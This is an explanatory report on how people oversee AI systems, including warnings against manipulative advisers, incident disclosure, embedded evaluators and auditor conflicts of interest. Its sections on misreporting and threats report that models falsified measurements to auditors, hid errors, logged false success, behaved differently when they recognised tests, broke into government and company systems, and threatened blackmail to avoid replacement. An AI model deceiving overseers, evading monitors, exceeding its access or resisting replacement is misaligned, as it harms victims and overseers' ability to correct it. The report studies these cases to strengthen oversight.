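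**Independent checks** need access to the evidence. In early tests by Levy and colleagues, AI judges were generally good at recognising manipulation on factual questions when they had the source documents, but could not recognise it without them. AI checkers can also be persuaded. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that AI models often shifted towards a clinician's convincing view without reliably judging whether it was correct, and that repeated pressure also affected them. A checker avoids some of this risk if it looks up each claim in the case file and never talks to the system it is checking.

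Specific **warnings** have the best direct evidence. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as whom to hire or which files a coding agent could open. In half the conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. People's choices matched that goal 65.4% of the time, including any who would have made the same choice anyway. When a second AI model watched the conversation and privately warned the person about suspected manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%. The warning model was weaker than the adviser, which is encouraging for people who have to supervise more capable systems.

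The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from honest advisers. Half of the conversations in the experiment involved a hidden goal, but in most workplaces the share should be far lower. If 10 in 1,000 conversations involved one, the same rates would mean that warnings prevented 3 or 4 bad decisions and led people to reject good advice about 85 times. Not all of those 85 rejections would be real losses, since people who refused a coding agent access to a folder usually offered it specific files instead. Still, warnings on every conversation make sense only where a manipulated decision would do much more harm than a needlessly cautious one.

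General labels are much weaker. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people trusted a text less when told that AI wrote it. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. An officer already knows she is dealing with AI, so a permanent notice on her screen probably adds very little.

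**Training people to resist persuasion** has some support. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training were afterwards less likely to be persuaded by AI in several realistic scenarios. Rather than rejecting everything, they viewed recommendations from AI that behaved ethically more positively. Neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the result, so it is unclear what an organisation would have to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues' coaching result does not count against such training, because they coached the people doing the persuading.

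### What an overseer loses by not listening

An officer who ignores everything the system says in its defence can't be talked out of a justified objection. She also can't learn that she is wrong. Whether she should listen depends partly on how often the system is right when the two of them disagree. The success rates from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* give a rough idea of what is at stake in 100 disagreements:

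| System is right in | Correct decisions if she ignores its arguments | If she hears them (first-trial rates) | If she hears them (final-trial rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases | 80 | 48 | 34 |
| 50 cases | 50 | 61 | 52 |
| 80 cases | 20 | 74 | 69 |

At these rates, hearing the arguments leads to more correct decisions if the system is right in at least about half of the disagreements. An office can estimate how often the system is right by re-examining a sample of them.

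This count gives all mistakes equal weight, though they are seldom equally harmful. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejected 282 safe requests and 18 dangerous ones. If the agent could argue about each rejection and succeeded at the first-trial rates, she would release about 231 of the safe requests, but also about 11 of the dangerous ones. This would reduce total harm only if releasing a dangerous request does less than about 21 times the harm of rejecting a safe one. If a dangerous request could do more harm than that, she should not reverse her rejection because of the agent's argument alone.

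She could hear part of what the system has to say without hearing all of it. The system could point her to a payslip she had missed and explain in two sentences why it matters, but not continue the debate. If she then finds the payslip in the employer's records, she has learned something true, however persuasive the system is. This arrangement keeps most of the useful information in cases that depend on a document. It would work less well when the system's reasoning is too long to fit into two sentences. In those cases, a second reviewer with more time is a better remedy than a longer message.

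An office can test its own arrangement by extending the seeded-error test. When a reviewer objects to a planted error, the system defends the error, and the tester records whether the reviewer keeps the objection. The tester does the same when a reviewer rejects a correct recommendation. Afterwards, the tester explains each case so that nobody keeps believing a false argument from the test.

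## Getting overseers accurate information

An officer who won't be talked out of a justified objection still needs accurate facts to form one. If her screen shows the wrong income, she may think carefully and still approve a wrong refusal. The same can happen to people further from the work. The head of the agency reads a monthly report that the supplier wrote, a regulator reads what the agency passes on, and the public reads what journalists could find out. All of them can be attentive and honest and still decide badly if their information is false, late, or selected by the party they oversee.

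### From the action to the public

| Step | What can go wrong | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Software logs what the system did | The log leaves out the action, or the agent writes the log itself | The agent enters "payslips checked" after failing to open them |
| A person or an AI model summarises the logs | The summary drops the details that matter | Forty failed look-ups become "minor technical issues" |
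| The developer reports to its customer | The developer picks the measures | The supplier reports processing speed but not successful appeals |
| Someone notifies the authorities | The notice comes late or goes to a person who can't act on it | A warning sits in a general inbox over a weekend |
| Officials and journalists inform the public | They repeat the developer's account, or false accounts drown it out | Three newspapers quote the same press release |

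People at the end of this chain usually can't see what happened at the beginning, so they can't correct earlier mistakes. Even if each of the five steps passed on an important fact nine times out of ten, the fact would get through all five only 59% of the time.

### Agents that misreport their work

The first account of what an agent did often comes from the agent itself, and it can be wrong, as when the log listed three pizzas but the cart held two. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests in which GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The rate of deception depended strongly on the goals in its instructions, so the tests don't show how common deception is in ordinary work. 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos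 gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, adds that OpenAI caught a model during training leaving instructions that told later versions to hide errors from users.

An agent does not have to deceive anyone to misinform them. Training that rewards convincing outputs can produce false reports of success, and an AI model can simply summarise badly. This happened to the people investigating one of the most serious incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and a third from another research organisation. They had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong,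 overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators' own report also acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.)

Testing seems to offer a way round this, since the tester watches what a model does instead of relying on its account. But models can sometimes recognise a test, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of being evaluated affected how models behaved. Suppose an agent hides failed work in 10% of ordinary jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tester will measure:

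10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%

More tests do not help, because they only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Even a model that never notices a test may behave differently elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about settings other than the one tested. A benefits office therefore has reason to plant its test cases in the normal queue and compare the results with records of real use.

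Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or automated monitors read it for signs of trouble. The reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat that the final answer conceals, but it may also omit what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that one of the company's models mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. In the same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, indicates that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Suspicious reasoning is still worth investigating, but its absence is only weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

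### Ninety-seven days to disclose a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

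| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 4 |
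| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 5 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 12 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened. The public heard about it after 97 days, 83 of which passed before OpenAI notified the agency.

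The longest delay arose because OpenAI had not checked its past training and evaluation runs. It found the breach only when it reviewed them after the Hugging Face attack. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts. The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Kwon apologised and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

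Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent that email. Australia's overseers had the legal power to investigate and a minister willing to use it, but for 83 days they depended entirely on OpenAI, the company they would have been investigating, to tell them about the breach.

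The government was slow too. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox, and staff rated the incident as low impact. Nobody told the Prime Minister's office or Australia's AI Safety Institute for nine days. By then a ministerial staffer was asking whether OpenAI might disclose the breach publicly, and the agency's head of information security planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about it without mutual consent. So the government, like OpenAI, had reasons to control what the public learned and when.

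OpenAI says it now monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

### Faked agreement and the denial of real evidence

Most people can't inspect a government portal or an AI model, so they partly judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. Coordinated accounts can fake that agreement. In the incident with the open-source maintainer, one agent used two accounts to tell a student he was mistaken.

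Regulators who consult the public have met the problem on a much larger scale. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Simple automated methods produced most of the fakes. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the government about the fake comments and asked it to disregard them.

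Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, warn that groups of AI-run accounts could now keep up such a campaign for months, adapting their posts to each community. They base this warning mainly on what the technology can do, and nobody has yet shown how much such groups change public opinion. A campaign could defend an AI system that deserves a ban or attack one that works well. In either case, the number of messages a legislature received would reflect the campaign's budget rather than public opinion.

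An agency can reduce the damage by weighing the arguments and evidence in comments instead of counting them, and by surveying a random sample of people when it needs to know how common a view is. Online surveys are also vulnerable. In 2025, Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass almost all the standard checks for fake respondents. Recruiting people by post or interviewing them in person costs more but makes a survey much harder to flood with fake responses.

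Convincing fakes also make it easier to dismiss true evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". If a leaked video showed a supplier's staff mocking claimants, the supplier could say that AI made it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on over 15,000 Americans, using real scandals involving politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but little among those who had seen video of it. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, so the tactic may now work better against video. Someone with a genuine recording should therefore keep the original file and a record of where it came from, and look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the recording.

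### Raw records beside summaries

The most direct remedy for a bad summary is to show the underlying record beside it. The benefits officer, for example, would see the payslip next to the stated income. The record should come from a source other than the agent, such as the payment system's list of transactions, because a log that the agent writes can repeat the agent's mistake. After OpenAI described what its agent had done, Medicare's operator, Services Australia, used its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything else.

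Overseers can't read every record, but they can check a random sample of summaries against the records to see whether the summaries are reliable. If 2% of the summaries contain a serious error, checking 150 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. An agency can write the right to access the records into its contract with the supplier, and this is probably the cheapest remedy here.

Searching records for incidents becomes expensive at the scale of an AI developer. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, with AI models doing much of the reading. Because AI summaries can be unreliable, people still have to check some of the records that the models mark as harmless.

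### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting laws are meant to stop developers from keeping quiet about incidents they know of. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

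| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours | |

The AI Act also has a general 15-day limit for high-risk systems such as the benefits tool, but this will matter mainly once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

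If these deadlines had covered the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's limit, 17 August under the EU's limit for cybersecurity breaches and 27 August under California's. OpenAI sent its email two weeks after the last of these dates. But the deadlines run only from when a company learns of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A developer that rarely looks for incidents will seldom have to report one, so a duty to monitor is at least as important as a duty to report.

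The definitions of a reportable incident leave a bigger gap. California's law covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An intrusion that exposed aggregate statistics would probably not qualify, and New York's law largely follows California's definition. Reports also go to the authorities named in the law, so an agency in Canberra would not have learned from them that its portal was open. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting, which OpenAI has said it would welcome.

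A broader definition would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and a small regulator could miss a serious one among them. A short first notice followed by a fuller report seems a good compromise. The authority also has to be ready to receive the notice. It can test this by sending a dummy warning to its own public address and timing how long the warning takes to reach someone who can switch off the affected system. In the Medicare case, reaching such a person took five days.

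### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can examine training runs, unreleased models and internal records without waiting for the developer to report on them.

The companies began keeping the promise within weeks, in different ways. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with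 OpenAI* details the nonprofit's terms and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed models, data and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
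| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Talking with staff is particularly difficult for assessors at OpenAI. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, and that employees help outsiders notice what they are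 missing (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The first phase of METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This narrow scope matters as much as the rules on talking to people, because if an agent broke into a portal during another run, METR could do excellent work and still miss it.

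Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed that argument using non-public material and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Someone who had read only the risk report would have been unlikely to reach that judgement with the same confidence.

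### Secrecy and security

Companies have some good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, and training details can help competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But outsiders sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk.

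This conflict arose in a review of Anthropic that METR published later, in November 2026. The review, which began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Half a year earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered four companies and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

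Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was describing. He also called the information commercially sensitive. An outsider who can't see the redacted evidence can't tell how much of it was redacted for safety and how much to protect the company's profits.

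If evaluators can say that redactions affected their conclusions, readers know how much they are relying on trust, but this doesn't let anyone check the evidence. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organisation being assessed. It would be better if a public authority with secure facilities received the unredacted version and settled disputes over what stays secret.

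Security justifies a much shorter delay in warning a victim privately than in telling the public. Announcing the Medicare weakness while the portal was online would have invited further attacks, but that reason for silence ended when the portal went offline on 15 September, nine days before the public heard of the breach. Security was also a reason for OpenAI to tell Services Australia sooner than the 29 days it took, because the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about.

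### Sources that the developer does not control

Overseers also get information that doesn't pass through the developer. Affected organisations have their own logs, claimants know when their money stops, and employees can reveal what a company leaves out if the law protects them from retaliation. Journalists and legislators can also demand documents. The detailed Medicare timeline became public on 23 November, 157 days after the breach, because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for the records.

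Several reports are worth little more than one if they share a source. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister contained almost the same statement, while the agency's staff were still going through their logs. Ministers then reassured the public that the impact was minor. This was probably true, and the government had also ordered a forensic investigation. But a newspaper reader could easily have counted OpenAI, the agency and the ministers as three sources when much of the reassurance may have come from OpenAI.

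A briefing can prevent this by listing who directly observed the facts behind each important claim and who has checked them since. The minister would have needed only a few seconds to read "OpenAI reports no access to patient records; our own log review is not finished," and she would have known which question to ask next.

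## Keeping overseers free of bribes and conflicts of interest

Accurate information leads to a correction only if the overseer is willing to act on it. If the software supplier has hinted that it might hire the benefits officer, or her bonus depends on how many files she closes, she might approve a refusal she knows is wrong. More likely, she will look less carefully for reasons to object.

### From bribes to output targets

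Bribery is the simplest case. It is illegal almost everywhere, and public examples involving people who oversee AI are hard to find. A threat works differently, because the overseer still wants to do her job properly but is too afraid to.

AI systems can make threats too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 AI models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, an executive planned to replace the model, which had read about his affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. This figure does not show how often such threats happen in real use, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other options and newer models have since replaced it. The result is still a reason to give at least two people the power to shut a system down, so that threatening one of them achieves little.

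Most pressures on overseers are legal:

- An employee who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if her objection delays a product.
- A regulator may hope to work for one of the companies she regulates.
- An outside evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model.
- A researcher may depend on a company for funding. In medicine, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.
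- A legislator may need campaign money, or fear that a company will spend it on her opponent.
- A reviewer may have output targets that punish her for objecting.

### A bonus for closing files

Suppose the officer works seven hours a day and earns a bonus of €1 for each file she closes. Approving a file after a glance takes two minutes, while reading it properly takes six. If she objects, she needs another 24 minutes to write down her reasons and contact the employer. One file in 20 contains an error, which she will find if she reads the file properly.

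| | Reads every file | Approves after a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per file | 7.2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Files closed per day | 58 | 210 |
| Errors stopped per day | about 3 | 0 |
| Errors approved per day | 0 | about 10 |
| Daily bonus | €58 | €210 |

The agency is in effect paying her €152 a day not to check, or about €52 for each error she would have stopped.

A penalty for missed errors would have to be very large to outweigh this. If the office re-examined 5% of the careless officer's approvals, it would find about one error every two days. Careful work would pay better only if the office deducted at least about €290 for each error found, which is almost five days of the careful officer's bonus. The office could instead count each objection as several closed files, but that would reward needless objections.

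A flat salary is simpler and removes the reward for carelessness, though it does not make anyone careful. It also shows the true cost of the check, because an agency needs 3.6 times as many officers if they all read their files.

### Capture without a corrupt person

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. This can happen even if every overseer is honest. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and fail companies in 60% of yearly audits. The other half are more lenient about borderline evidence and fail companies in 20%. Each company keeps its auditor after a pass and picks a new one at random after a fail.

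A strict auditor then keeps a client for an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 years, and a lenient one for 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 years. In the long run, lenient auditors carry out 75% of the audits, and the share of audits that end in a fail drops from 40% to 30%, even though nobody has lied or lowered their standards. The drop would be larger if companies deliberately looked for lenient auditors.

Auditors may also come to share their clients' views. Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were the only cause of biased audits, changing how auditors are hired and paid would achieve little. An experiment in India tested such a change.

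### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

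Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around two large cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying about 24,000.
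3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these repeat measurements earned more.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The usual price of an audit was too low to cover all the required measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

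Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, this fell to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this, and capping their readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant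 exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they led to a serious penalty.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

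### Applying the result to AI audits

An auditor that an AI company picks and pays has the same conflict of interest, but three differences make the remedy harder to apply to AI.

Parts of an AI audit can be repeated, just as engineers can repeat a pollution reading at the same pipe. A second team can rerun a safety test or check whether a company reported its incidents on time. But an auditor may also have to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts can disagree about that.

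Gujarat also had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has only a few leading developers and only a few organisations that can currently audit them. Even with three auditors, choosing one at random would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with repeat work. Because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works, assignments should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for other complex audits.

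Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant, but in Illinois a large AI developer that skips its required audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing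 method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to commission a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the Act's safety requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

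California has since added a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, which the governor has signed, according to CIO Dive. The register prepares for audits that later laws might require, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but does not itself require any. The California entries below are based on summaries by CalMatters and the bill tracker LegiPlex written before the bill was signed, so some details may have changed.

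| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer | Apparently the audited company |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company, as the accord sets no rule | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | Apparently the audited company |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | Presumably the company | The developer, as the Act sets no limit | Apparently the company; the state can also remove an auditor from the register |
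| Who gets the report? | A committee of the company's board | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state | The audited company |

All three leave the main conflict of interest in place. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, which rules out shareholdings and fees that depend on a good result. But an auditor who delivers a damning report in 2028 can still lose the contract for 2029, and so has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves face the same conflict.

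The Illinois General Assembly could fix much of this without building a new system. The Act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it. The state could collect audit fees the same way, assign the auditors itself and receive their reports directly. It could also require a developer that dismisses an auditor early to explain why to the attorney general.

### Employees with shares and secrets

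An AI company's employees are often the first to notice a danger, and they may have the most to lose by reporting it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that its documents allowed it to take back shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from these terms.

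Illinois now bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who tell the state, a federal authority or a responsible manager about dangers, and from using contracts to stop those employees from reporting. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with their directors every quarter. California's SB 53 contains similar protections. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

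The Illinois Act's protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, although others may have rights under the state's general whistleblower law. To be protected, a report must concern either a violation of the Act or a specific danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported something like the Medicare breach might not qualify. The Act also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

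Broader protections exist in the European Union and have been proposed in the United States. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they also protect contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report serious dangers or security weaknesses, and would stop companies from making them sign these rights away.

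Laws against retaliation don't remove the pressure that comes from owning shares. Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of her company's shares, and her warning delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 5%. She loses $100,000, even though nobody has retaliated against her. A company could reduce this pressure by paying safety staff more in salary and less in shares, and by not tying their bonuses to launch dates. It might then struggle to recruit them, since colleagues with more shares could become much richer.

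### Money in the November 2026 elections

Legislators decide what all other overseers are allowed to do, and AI companies and investors spent heavily on electing them in 2026. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants a single national approach to AI regulation. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also signed the White House accord, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who favour more government oversight. It has raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*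 (2026).

CNBC added up what groups on both sides had reported spending on congressional races by 20 October, as relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*:

| | Leading the Future network | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | about $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | about $8 million | $6.9 million |

These amounts add up to $73 million, but CNBC gives a total of about $78.5 million and does not explain the difference. The figures exclude the last two weeks of the campaign and all state elections. Meta alone had announced $65 million for state contests (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Some related nonprofits can also pay for political advertisements without naming their donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*,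 2026).

The spending did not reliably win elections. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written state AI safety rules. He lost 35% to 39%, although a group backed by Anthropic had spent about $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, a Republican candidate for the Senate lost even though two committees that support the industry spent $4.8 million backing him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Groups that want stricter rules also had mixed results.

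Counting winners is a poor way to measure influence. Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates whom observers already expected to win, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Those candidates might have won without the money, but they may still feel grateful for it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate legislators out of regulating AI at all. Election results can't confirm or refute this, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves little trace. Researchers would need to compare what legislators proposed and how they voted before and after the spending.

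Anthropic's donations also create a conflict of interest, even for people who agree with its policies. A legislator who owes her seat partly to one AI company may find it hard to order that company to correct its model.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company rewarding a lenient auditor with repeat work | Side payments, and sympathy for the industry as a whole |
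| Pooled payment | A client cutting the fee of an auditor who objects | An auditor who takes the fee and does little work |
| Separation of roles | The person who judges a product gaining from its approval | Pressure from a manager who oversees both roles |
| Cooling-off period | An overseer moving straight to a company she has just judged | Hopes of a job there later |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | The conflict itself |

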